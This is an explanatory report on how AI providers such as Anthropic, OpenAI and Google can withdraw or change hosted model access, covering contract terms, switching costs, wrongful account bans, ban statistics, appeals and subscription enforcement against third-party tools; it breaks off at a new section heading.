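# Dependence on hosted AI services that can be withdrawn, and the case for local models

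## How access to a hosted model can be withdrawn or changed

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. People use it by typing into an app, and firms' software sends it requests through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The customer has permission to send requests but no copy of the model. The provider can restrict or end that permission, or change the model while leaving the permission in place.

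Hosted models serve most users well most of the time. Users don't have to buy special hardware, they get improvements without effort, and the provider can cut off someone who is using the model to write malware. But the provider can use the same controls to cut off any other user, including an accountant doing ordinary work.

### The path of a request

Suppose the accountant asks a hosted model to summarise a lease. The provider's servers first check the account: who is asking, whether they have paid, and often where they are. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), for instance, developers may use the service only within an available region. Nobody can miss a block at this point, because the login or the API key stops working. Throttling, which means slowing or rationing an account's requests, is easier to mistake for a busy server. Anthropic may throttle, suspend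 or terminate users who break its usage policy, according to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Without Notice*. (ConductAtlas archives companies' terms and logs the changes.)

The app or API, which comes next, determines which models the user can pick, which tools the model can use, such as web search, and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives with each new question. A cut in that history is much harder to spot than a missing menu item, since the only symptom is that the model seems forgetful.

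An API request specifies a model either by a dated name, which refers to a snapshot that the provider keeps fixed, or by an undated name, which points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI offered both for GPT-4o. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), "chatgpt-4o-latest" gave API customers the version then running in ChatGPT, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" stayed the same. Software that used the first name could start getting different answers without any change to its code. OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026. When Wu wrote, OpenAI had published no snapshot of the later version that name pointed to, so customers who had built around that version had no fixed copy of it to move to.

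The name of a hosted model doesn't always determine which model answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. Wu notes that in September 2025 OpenAI announced it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Unless the app shows the switch, the user can only guess at it from the tone and speed of the replies.

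The provider usually adds its own instructions before the chosen model sees the user's question. These instructions are normally hidden from the user and cover manner, tools and subjects to avoid. The provider can rewrite them in an afternoon without changing the model. Safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, check the request, the answer or both, and block what they score as harmful. A stricter threshold produces more refusals, and the user cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier. Developers who use Gemini through the API choose some of these settings themselves, though Google forbids them to bypass the filters and may review applications with looser settings.

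Finally, a provider can change the model itself by further training its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and serving the result under a name that has no version date. Users have trouble detecting this because hosted models normally choose their words partly at random, so a different answer to the same question doesn't prove that the model has changed. To detect a change, a user needs a fixed set of test questions and a record of the old answers, which ordinary users have no reason to keep.

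A customer can also lose access to other cloud services because of how it uses a hosted model. In Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* documentation, Google says it stores flagged prompts for up to 30 days, during which authorised employees may read them and contact the customer. If abuse is severe, repeated or uncorrected, the customer can lose access to Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, or to Google Cloud services more broadly, which may include those hosting its website and databases.

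Afridi and colleagues argue that routing, tools, safety tuning and interface have become part of the system a user effectively gets, which makes simple comparisons between models unreliable. It also means that customers who complain know the service has changed but often cannot say which part of it.

### Four different events

Complaints that a provider "took the model away" cover at least four things.

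| Event | Who can set it off | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| An account closes | The provider's staff, an automated system, or an employer who administers the account | The login or key fails, while other customers carry on |
| A model retires | The provider | The account works, but requests to that model fail or go to another one |
| Behaviour changes | The provider, at almost any layer | Often nothing except different answers |
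| A region or group loses access | A government, or the provider applying the law or its own policy | Many accounts fail at once, whatever their owners did |

Access can depend on a user's employer or a provider's suppliers. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an account opened with a work email address may move into the employer's business account, and the employer's administrator can then restrict or remove access. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend a customer if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to deliver the service.

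Each of these events calls for a different defence. An appeal may reopen an account closed by mistake, but it won't bring back a retired model. Specifying a model snapshot guards against silent changes to the weights until the provider retires that snapshot. If a whole country loses access, a second account with the same provider won't help, and an account with a rival may not either if the rival is subject to the same government.

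### What the contracts allow

Services outside AI also reserve broad suspension rights. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* reports such a provision at 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The provisions differ in who must be convinced of a violation, how much warning the customer gets, and who pays if the provider is wrong.

Consumers are in the weakest position. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that the use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. It does not promise a warning in those cases, but the user can appeal afterwards. If it discontinues a service altogether, it promises advance notice and a refund of anything prepaid and unused. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to change, suspend or discontinue the service, or one person's access to it, "at any time without notice",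 though the company says it will "strive" to give reasonable notice when it stops offering a service. It gives no refund to subscribers it removes for a violation, but returns the unused part of the fee to those it removes for any other reason, at least if they subscribed through the website.

Google promises individuals somewhat more. ConductAtlas quotes terms under which Google will give notice "when reasonably possible", describe its reason and offer a chance to fix the problem before acting against an account. Google (2024) also promised reasonable notice before ending a service and a chance to export one's content, except in urgent situations. Google replaced that version of its terms in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* alters that promise.

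Business customers get more procedural protection, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differ. OpenAI's May 2025 business contract lets it suspend a customer when the law requires it, when the customer has violated the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or to prevent or stop a security emergency. OpenAI will make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first and to restore access once the problem is fixed. It has no general right to end the contract early without cause, whereas Anthropic can do so on 30 days' notice. Anthropic may also suspend a business if it "reasonably believes" that serving the customer would materially raise the cost of providing the service, or that the customer or any of the customer's own users is breaking the rules. A company that has built a chatbot on Claude can therefore lose access because of something a visitor typed.

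Under a "reasonably believes" standard, a provider that closes an innocent customer's account on reasonable but mistaken evidence has probably kept to the contract. The customer then bears nearly all of the loss, since Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. OpenAI excludes lost profits in most cases and generally caps what it owes a business at the previous twelve months' fees. For consumers, the cap is $100 or a year's payments at OpenAI, $100 or six months' payments at Anthropic, and $200 or a year's fees at Google, whichever is greater in each case.

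Customers have the least protection against changes in a model's behaviour. OpenAI promises to email business customers when an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that makes a model terser or more likely to refuse requests may not meet that test. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also allow it to remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built, for any reason and without notice.

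Providers often have a decent argument for suspending access without notice. A warning would give someone with a stolen API key more time to use it, and a legal order may take effect immediately. Anthropic says advance notice may not be feasible in cases of abuse, legal requirements, and security or operability problems, and Google's list is nearly identical. But the need to act quickly is a much weaker justification for leaving a customer without an explanation afterwards. Google promises to give its reason, which suggests that a very large provider can accept an obligation to explain.

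### Why leaving is expensive

A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor, but switching can be expensive. A hypothetical translation agency with nine staff has spent a year writing several dozen prompts and adjusting them until one model's drafts needed little correction. It has also uploaded glossaries and past translations, and its staff have learned which mistakes that model tends to make. Even if a rival offered an equally good model at the same price, the agency would have to rewrite and retest its prompts, transfer its files and retrain its staff. If that took 300 hours at $50 an hour, switching would cost $15,000.

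That $15,000 is the agency's switching cost. If the agency plans two years ahead, a rival has to be more than $625 a month cheaper ($15,000 divided by 24) before switching saves money. The current provider could raise its price by nearly that much and keep the customer. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A buyer is in a weaker bargaining position once it has made investments that are worth little with any other supplier. The agency would also have little time to react, because OpenAI can apply new list prices to business customers 14 days after posting them, and Anthropic can do so no more than 30 days after.

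Hold-up has limits as an explanation. Providers set one public price for thousands of customers and want new ones, so exploiting existing customers damages their reputation with everyone else. The theory also doesn't explain mistaken bans well, because a provider gains nothing by expelling a paying customer. Switching costs do explain how much damage those bans cause. With a month's notice, the agency can do its 300 hours of migration work while the old model is still running, but without notice its translators have to wait until the work is done. If all nine translators can do nothing else in the meantime, at $50 an hour they cost $3,600 a day, and the interruption costs more than the migration within one working week.

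Customers cannot transfer some of the work they put into a hosted model. Developers have been able to tune Gemini models on their own examples, and Google may keep those examples for re-tuning "when supported models change". The examples can be reused, but the model has to be tuned again and the customer has to retest it. Customers can also lose files if the provider holds the only copy. OpenAI deletes a business customer's content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions, and Anthropic may choose to delete a consumer's.

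The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improvement, which he called voice. Wu applies these ideas to AI models and adds that switching to an available substitute may not work if people cannot take their established ways of working with them. Wu also draws on Engels, who argued in 2016 that users who cannot take their data elsewhere lose negotiating power when prices or services change, though the effect on competition depends on the market.

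When leaving a provider is costly, customers have to rely more on complaining, which works best when many people do it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after a public outcry, but retired it from ChatGPT six months later. A nine-person agency is too small to raise an outcry. It can appeal, and if that fails, Anthropic's business contract prescribes up to 45 days of informal talks before arbitration, although either side may ask a court for an order sooner. At $3,600 a day, a 45-day delay would be expensive for the agency.

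### Open-weight and local models

A person or firm can avoid depending on a provider by running a local model, which is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on hardware they control. There is no account for a provider to close, and the weights stay the same until the owner replaces them. Many companies also host open-weight models for customers. These companies can still suspend an account, but the customer can move the same model to another host or run it in-house, which is impossible if the weights are secret.

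Control over software depends on its licence and on whether it works without the provider, not only on where it is installed. For example, some OpenAI services include components that customers install on their own systems, but OpenAI's terms require customers to delete them when the contract ends. To control a model, a user needs the weights, permission to keep using them, and owned or rented machines that can run them.

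The owner of a local model gains that control but gives up some capability and convenience, and has to spend money. Providers generally don't release their strongest models for local use, and the owner has to obtain suitable hardware, install updates and find someone to repair the system when it fails. The translation agency may only need a local model as a backup. A modest one that can produce rough drafts for a week would not replace its usual supplier, but it would keep nine people working while the agency waits for an answer to its appeal.

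## Company accounts closed by mistake, and the published ban figures

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic closed all of the more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, without warning. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, made the case public by posting a screenshot of Anthropic's email on X. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces the text. Anthropic wrote that it had revoked access because its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of usage policy violations, which its staff had then reviewed. It did not name the rule or the conduct. Belo had to fill in a Google Form to appeal.

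Belo's staff could no longer use their integrations (connections between Claude and the firm's other software), skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) or conversation histories. Molina described all of these as lost or, at best, on indefinite hold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and that it was unclear whether the publicity had helped. Molina wrote that the closure had apparently been a false positive, and thanked Twitter.

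Nearly everything known about the case comes from Molina, but the quick reinstatement supports the claim that Anthropic made a mistake. How the mistake happened is less clear. *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, blames automated safeguards, though its text is marked as AI-generated. Anthropic, however, said in its email that people had checked the signals. Either the reviewers agreed with a wrong result, or the review was less thorough than the email implied.

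In Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026), Molina advised other firms never to rely on a single AI platform. Using two costs more money, and Molina acknowledged that a firm has to train its staff on both and maintain two sets of integrations.

Three days after the Belo closure, employees of an agricultural technology company woke up to similar emails. One of them, using the name alpinisme, described the episode on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The story rests on that anonymous account. The opening post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, put the number of suspended users at about 70. Later that day alpinisme corrected it to 110, because the first number was out of date. index.vn's *Anthropic suspends all 110 company accounts without warning* calls the firm American, a detail missing from the employee's post.

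Each email offered its recipient a personal appeal, so the employee at first assumed the ban was individual and searched recent conversations for the offence. Colleagues then compared notes on Slack and realised that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation. The administrators had received no warning either. A day and a half after submitting the form, the firm had heard nothing. It had also written to an Anthropic employee who had joined the public discussion of Belo's case, but received no reply. Staff could only guess whether their questions about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered the ban.

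Anthropic didn't suspend the firm's separate API account. Its keys kept working and a renewal bill arrived, but the administrators could no longer see the firm's usage or charges because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, argues that this split is more dangerous than the ban. An administrator who suspects a problem has to log in to inspect the logs, replace the keys and stop the spending. If a thief had stolen one of the firm's keys, the thief could have kept spending while the administrators were locked out.

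The damage was probably smaller than at Belo. When commenters criticized the firm for depending on one supplier, alpinisme replied that it also used other AI tools and that Claude was not essential to its operations. Molina, by contrast, described Belo's team as "paralyzed", according to index.vn's *Argentine fintech Belo suffers disruption*.

### OpenAI's wrongful suspensions in June 2026

OpenAI made a similar mistake on 5 June 2026. "An issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," it wrote on its public status page. Pulsetic, a company that monitors websites, kept a time-stamped copy of the updates in *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). OpenAI began investigating at 13:26, acknowledged the wrongful suspensions at 15:19 and declared the incident resolved at 16:09. But at 21:19 it was still finding more affected users, and it finally closed the incident at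 06:16 the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began investigating. Pulsetic lists the duration as 2 hours 42 minutes, which covers only the period up to the first "resolved".

OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had suspended or what the issue was, according to a local news article, *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. The article also describes users whose appeals were rejected almost at once, apparently by an automated system. An automated appeal is little use against a system-wide fault if the system reviewing it relies on the same faulty information as the one that suspended the account.

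Some users fell between the mass repair and the ordinary appeals process. A student who lost access on 5 June wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that others had their accounts back while several days of emails had produced no reply. In another forum thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support reply suggested that one user's appeal might have gone through before the wider fix, and that any account still suspended probably needed an individual review. (The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, most likely a slip for 5 June.)

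More complaints followed around 25 June. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl described losing a ChatGPT account after paying for it for over three years and renewing four days earlier. Automated replies rejected every appeal until the user posted publicly and an OpenAI employee took up the case. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a security researcher whom OpenAI had approved for defensive hacking work reported the same treatment. OpenAI staff said in that thread that they were investigating the bans. One participant later got their account back with an apology for the incorrect deactivation, but it was on the free plan even though their subscription was paid into July.

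The cause is less clear this time. On 25 June OpenAI reported that it had wrongly cancelled a small number of subscriptions, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4932* (2026). OpenAI also said that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited some accounts' use of Codex, its coding tool. Forum users concluded that these faults had caused the bans, which is plausible but unproven. People who post on a support forum are also self-selected, and some may have broken the rules.

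### How one user can cost a whole firm its access

Neither Belo nor the agricultural firm reported learning what had set off its ban, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a single employee was responsible. Under its terms, Anthropic holds a customer responsible for all activity under its account and can suspend the account over one user's violation. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company similarly ties warnings to API customers to thresholds of violating behaviour across the entire API account, so one user's repeated requests for malware can count against the account even if every other user follows the rules.

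Anthropic's software also seems to treat even a one-person account as an organisation. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a programmer working alone describes getting an error message about a "disabled organization". The simplest enforcement action may therefore be to disable a whole organisation, whether it has one member or 110.

Providers have sensible reasons to close a whole organisation's account. Colleagues share keys, files and automated workflows, so the provider often can't tell which person sent a request. Closing the whole account also immediately stops a fraudster who registers a company, fills it with fake employees and moves to the next seat each time one is blocked.

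But the policy puts large firms at greater risk of wrongful closure than small ones. Suppose each legitimate user has an independent 0.1% chance each year of being wrongly flagged, and any flag closes the whole organisation. A firm with n users then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of wrongful closure each year, which is 0.1% for a freelancer, 5.8% for a firm with 60 users and 10.4% for one with 110. Real enforcement is presumably less crude, since Anthropic mentioned many signals and a staff review in its email to Belo. Still, to keep the risk of error equal, a provider needs much stronger evidence to close an organisation than to close a single seat.

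The employee at the agricultural firm also objected that a disgruntled colleague or a careless intern could get everyone locked out. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that an attacker could do the same by getting into one account and typing forbidden questions. Suspending only the flagged user at first, and telling the administrator, would deal with most such cases. It would fail where the administrator is part of the fraud, so a provider would still need the power to close all of an organisation's accounts. It could reserve that power for organisations with no payment history, or for those where the abuse continues after the first suspension.

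### Why providers automate, and why they explain so little

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would have taken about 2,100 people working full time for those six months. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the classifiers the company uses instead, which are versions of Claude instructed or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. The company separately compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material.

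When abuse is rare, even very accurate classifiers like these can be wrong about most of the users they flag. If 1,000 of a million business users are abusive, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 950 abusive users and 999 innocent ones, so just over half of its flags are wrong. Among new accounts that share a stolen credit card, almost all are abusive, so automatic closure makes few mistakes. A provider that uses the same procedure for both groups will treat long-standing customers badly.

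Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to respond to new threats. Those classifiers block individual requests, which is a much smaller penalty than a ban, and customers can contest some of these blocks through a separate process. In an email that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic told a customer approved for defensive security work to submit the details of any request blocked by mistake so that its team could review the block. Belo had no specific request to submit for this kind of review.

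Providers withhold details partly because abusers would learn from them. Someone running a phishing operation can open twenty accounts, change one thing in each and see which ones stay open. If each closure notice quoted the offending message and the rule it broke, the operator would need far fewer accounts to find a wording that gets through. A detailed notice to an employer could also reveal what a particular employee had typed.

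These are good reasons for hiding how detection works, but weaker reasons for hiding the category of the offence. An honest firm told "suspected malware, one user, 16 April" can investigate, while a criminal who was writing malware learns little from it. OpenAI says in its help pages that its closure notice contains the reason, but the forum posts from June suggest that this varies. One user's notice alleged "Cyber Abuse", which is at least a category, while another user reported a generic policy message.

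### What Anthropic's ban figures can and cannot show

Anthropic publishes its enforcement totals twice a year on its Transparency Hub. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and roughly ten times as many for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
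|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose almost eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. These totals are consistent with Anthropic becoming more careless about whom it banned, better at reviewing appeals, or more willing to give people a second chance. Anthropic overturned at least 42,000 bans on appeal in six months, or about 230 a day.

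The 0.37% figure does not mean that Anthropic is right 99.63% of the time. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that a provider bans, and calculating it requires the number of legitimate accounts, which these totals don't include. Customers might also want to know what share of bans are mistaken, but the 0.37% figure is a poor guide to that too, for several reasons.

People who create fake accounts in bulk rarely appeal, and they can greatly increase the number of bans. Suppose that 11 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were such fake accounts, and that all 42,000 reversals came from the other 400,000. Anthropic would then have reversed about one in ten bans of genuine users. Nobody outside the company knows the true split, because Anthropic publishes no breakdown by reason or type of customer.

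Many wrongly banned users never appeal either. Some open an account with a competitor, and others assume that nobody will answer. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, as OpenAI's users found in June. The number of mistaken bans can be estimated as

mistaken bans = bans overturned ÷ (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed).

If every wrongly banned user appealed and every such appeal succeeded, the number of mistaken bans in early 2026 would be 42,000. If one in five appealed and half of those succeeded, it would be 420,000, or 3.7% of all bans. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the appeal and success rates for wrongly banned users, which Anthropic has not published. The estimate would be too high if Anthropic overturned some bans out of leniency towards people who had broken the rules.

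Timing also makes the figures harder to interpret, since a person banned in June may appeal in July and get a decision in September. Anthropic counts appeals but doesn't say how many it had decided by the end of the period. If 100,000 of the 398,000 were still undecided, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14.1% rather than 10.6%.

The definition of a ban may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its supported regions policy (Anthropic, 2026). This may only be a change of wording, but if Anthropic began counting closures it had previously left out, part of the later rise comes from the change in counting. It is also unclear from the totals whether the Belo closure counts as one ban or more than 60.

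People banned because of their location may have done nothing harmful. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some holders of Chinese passports kept their access and others lost it. Anthropic's policy depends on where users are and who owns their company. A passport shows neither, so a ban based only on a passport could exclude a Chinese engineer who has lived in Berlin for a decade.

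The other providers' mistaken suspensions are harder to count. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it wrongly suspended on 5 June. Google has also reversed suspensions in bulk. A reply to vrbarros, in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, announced an automated unban of "all affected accounts" on Google's coding tool but did not give a number.

### Appeals, European law and contracts

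A banned Claude user can request a review by logging in and filling out a form. The process has been slow. Anthropic warned of delays from high email volumes on its earlier Google Form, *Account Ban Appeal*, and now has a similar warning on its help page. Yet 398,000 appeals in half a year is manageable. At half an hour each, they would require about 220 full-time reviewers, a small team for a company that serves customers worldwide.

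Anthropic has improved the procedure for organisations. Its help page now says that organisations paused because of unusual activity are placed "on hold". When members whose own accounts are in good standing log in, they see which organisation is affected and can click a button to request a review. This notice would have spared the agricultural firm's staff from searching through their own conversations, though it would not have told them the cause. Banned users on the individual plans, from Free to Ultra, can usually still download their data.

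OpenAI includes an appeal link in its emailed closure notice and has a separate form for people who can't access the email. OpenAI asks for the account's identifiers, an explanation of why the closure was a mistake and, if someone else may have used the account, the dates and the steps taken to secure it. Users who never received an email must contact ordinary support.

European users may have stronger rights under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. A hosting service, meaning one that stores material its users provide, must give clear and specific reasons when it suspends an account over that material, including the facts behind the decision, the rule involved and any use of automated systems. An online platform, which also distributes users' material to the public, must handle complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and cannot decide them using software alone.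 A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute body, although its decisions are not binding.

It is hard to tell when these duties apply to a chatbot. Anthropic states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act. Its overview does not list them, but its description of enforcement for the covered services mentions user reports and the blocking of web addresses by its search supplier, which suggests that web search is one of them. A private conversation between an accountant and a model looks much less like a public platform, because nobody else sees it. If a European firm lost access as Belo did, the complaint rules might therefore not cover the part of the service it lost. Belo could not have used those rules at all, because it is in Argentina.

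The Act may also explain an inconsistency in Anthropic's help pages. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes a page that promises a warning before suspension, and notes that the promise appears in guidance on illegal content and unfounded reports. The Act requires platforms to warn people before suspending them for frequently posting plainly illegal content or repeatedly filing baseless complaints. Anthropic's guidance probably restates that duty rather than promising to warn everyone.

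For most businesses the contract matters more than the Act, and Anthropic's standard contract protects customers less against suspension than against termination. To terminate a customer for a serious breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, describe the breach and let the customer fix it. For a suspension, it only has to make reasonable efforts to send written notice, which need not describe the problem. A firm facing termination for breach can therefore keep working through the 30 days, whereas a suspension can take effect at once and has no fixed end. Anthropic promises to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem, which a customer suspended by mistake cannot do because there is no problem to fix.

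Customers can ask for better terms, since Anthropic's contract allows amendments that both sides sign. A useful amendment would require Anthropic to suspend the flagged user before suspending the whole firm, state the category of the violation within a day, and have a named person review the decision by a deadline. It would also keep the billing page open to administrators. A firm with 110 seats may not have enough bargaining power to get all these terms.

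Some firms buy access through a larger supplier instead. In the thread that alpinisme started, one commenter recommended using Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, arguing that a company banned by Amazon would have bigger problems than losing Claude. The firm still depends on an outside supplier, but one that it already relies on and may know how to reach.

Smaller firms can limit the damage from a mistaken ban in advance by keeping one administrator login separate from everyday use, setting spending alerts with their bank or card issuer, and storing a list of API keys outside the provider's dashboard. These steps let the firm see what it is paying for and shut down its own software while it waits for a reply, but they don't prevent the ban.

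## Subscribers cut off for outside tools, shared accounts and resale

Providers sell the same models by subscription and through an API. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee to use the provider's own apps up to a limit, while an API customer pays for every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads or writes. Heavy users get far more for their money from a subscription. In 2026 Anthropic and Google cut off customers who used subscriptions for work the companies wanted to sell through the API, and OpenAI may have done the same.

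### How much more a subscription buys

The price gap matters most for agents, which are programs that have a model work through a task in many steps. The model rereads the relevant files and earlier results at each step. Suppose a coding task takes 40 steps, and the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each one, for a total of 2 million read and 40,000 written. API prices vary between models, but at an illustrative $1 per million tokens read (after a discount for repeated text) and $25 per million written, the task costs $3. A programmer who runs 20 such tasks on each of 22 working days would pay $1,320 a month.

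Anthropic's Ultra plan costs $200 a month and its Max plan $100, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT要和Codex抢额度了！奥特曼一声令下，12月Token全部合池* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. If Ultra's weekly limit allows all 440 tasks, the programmer saves $1,120 a month. The plan pays for itself after 67 tasks, or about three per working day. Someone who asks ten short questions a day, each with 3,000 tokens read and 500 written, would owe only $3.41 a month at the same API rates. Such light users make a flat fee workable for the provider.

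The $1,120 overstates any loss to Anthropic, because API prices include a margin. An outside tool makes the weekly limit easier to reach, though not higher, because an agent can work all night. If Anthropic had set its price expecting subscribers to use a fifth of their allowance on average, a tool that led them to use all of it would multiply their computing use by five without bringing in more revenue.

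Resellers can exploit the gap more directly. With software that makes a subscription behave like an API, a reseller could sell that $1,320 of monthly use at half price, collecting $660 and paying Anthropic $200. Friends who share one login do much the same on a smaller scale. 新智元 describes heavy users of OpenAI's Codex who signed in to several $20 plans on one computer and switched accounts whenever an allowance ran out.

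### Anthropic's block on outside tools

When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the program receives a digital credential that it attaches to later requests. *Appendix G*, part of a programmer's study of Claude Code's source code, describes each step of this exchange. OpenCode and other outside tools had offered the same login. OpenCode lets programmers switch between models from different companies, and with this login a subscriber could run it on a Claude plan without paying extra.

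In January 2026 Anthropic's servers began refusing such requests and returning an error message that the credential was authorised only for Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, explained on X that outside tools produced unusual traffic and sent none of the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, so Anthropic could not easily help users with questions about limits or bans. Anthropic also admitted that its abuse filters had banned some users of these tools by mistake.

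The missing data is a problem for a support team, but it can't be the whole reason for the block. A programmer who connects OpenCode with an API key doesn't send Claude Code diagnostics either, yet Anthropic directs developers to use such keys. The main difference is that the API customer pays per token. The traffic argument is stronger, because filters for stolen or resold subscriptions presumably compare an account's activity with normal use of Anthropic's apps. Those filters could flag an honest OpenCode user as a reseller, which would explain the mistaken bans.

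Anthropic then confused people about the rule. In February it updated its documentation to say that using a subscription credential "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* from Engineer's Codex. After an outcry, Shihipar called the update a "docs clean up" and said nothing was changing. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, quotes further replies in which he said that subscribers could hold several Max accounts and that enforcement was aimed at people reselling tokens. He also said that Anthropic wanted to encourage local experiments with its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but that a business built on the kit should use an API key.

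These replies allowed more than the documentation did, and a subscriber could not safely rely on either. PiunikaWeb reported on an X post by a user who said they lost their account just after renewing for twelve months. The user blamed a Mac app they had built with Claude Code to track their own usage, but only Anthropic knows whether that was the reason.

The current rule, in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, is narrower than the February wording. It forbids developers to offer a Claude login in their own applications or to send requests through their users' plans. Subscription logins are for "ordinary use" of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. According to another copy of the page, Anthropic may enforce these restrictions without prior notice. The rule clearly covers OpenCode, which removed its built-in Claude login on 19 March, but it is less clear whether it covers a subscriber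 who writes a small script for personal use and leaves it running overnight.

Anthropic tightened its policy again in April with what *Appendix G* calls a ban on third-party tools. By July, according to Vexa's *Model credentials licensing*, it also had a help article with credit rules for subscribers who use the Agent SDK. Credits address the cost directly by letting subscribers experiment without drawing on an allowance that Anthropic priced for other uses.

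### Google's action against OpenClaw users

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers with whichever model they choose. In February 2026 Google cut off paying subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to their plans through the login for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) summarised reports that Google had banned hundreds of AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

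In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers report that Antigravity stopped working and displayed a message about a violation of the terms of service. They list losses of AI services, including access to Gemini through the API for some people and tools such as Deep Research in the Gemini app for one. The opening post mentions a company that had half of its Pro accounts blocked in a day.

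Most of those who posted had received no warning. One participant disagreed, saying Google had published a warning, but a poor one that should have appeared inside Antigravity. Two others defended Google, one of whom thought the terms plainly reserved subscriptions for official tools and required API keys for everything else. Another customer had also used OpenClaw with Anthropic and OpenAI subscriptions, which still worked, so it was easy to assume that Google allowed it too.

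Google handled the aftermath badly, if these accounts are accurate. Its Cloud and consumer support teams each referred people to the other. Google kept charging for the plans, and one customer who was refused a refund planned to reverse the payment through their bank. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, another Ultra subscriber still had no reply on the fourth day and had begun moving data and subscriptions elsewhere.

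Google said "malicious use" had degraded the service, according to 第一财经. Heavy agent traffic could well have slowed Antigravity for other users, but "malicious" poorly describes a customer who connects a popular program to a plan they pay $250 a month for. Google could have refused OpenClaw's requests without cutting off the subscribers' access to Antigravity.

### OpenAI's device limits and the November deactivations

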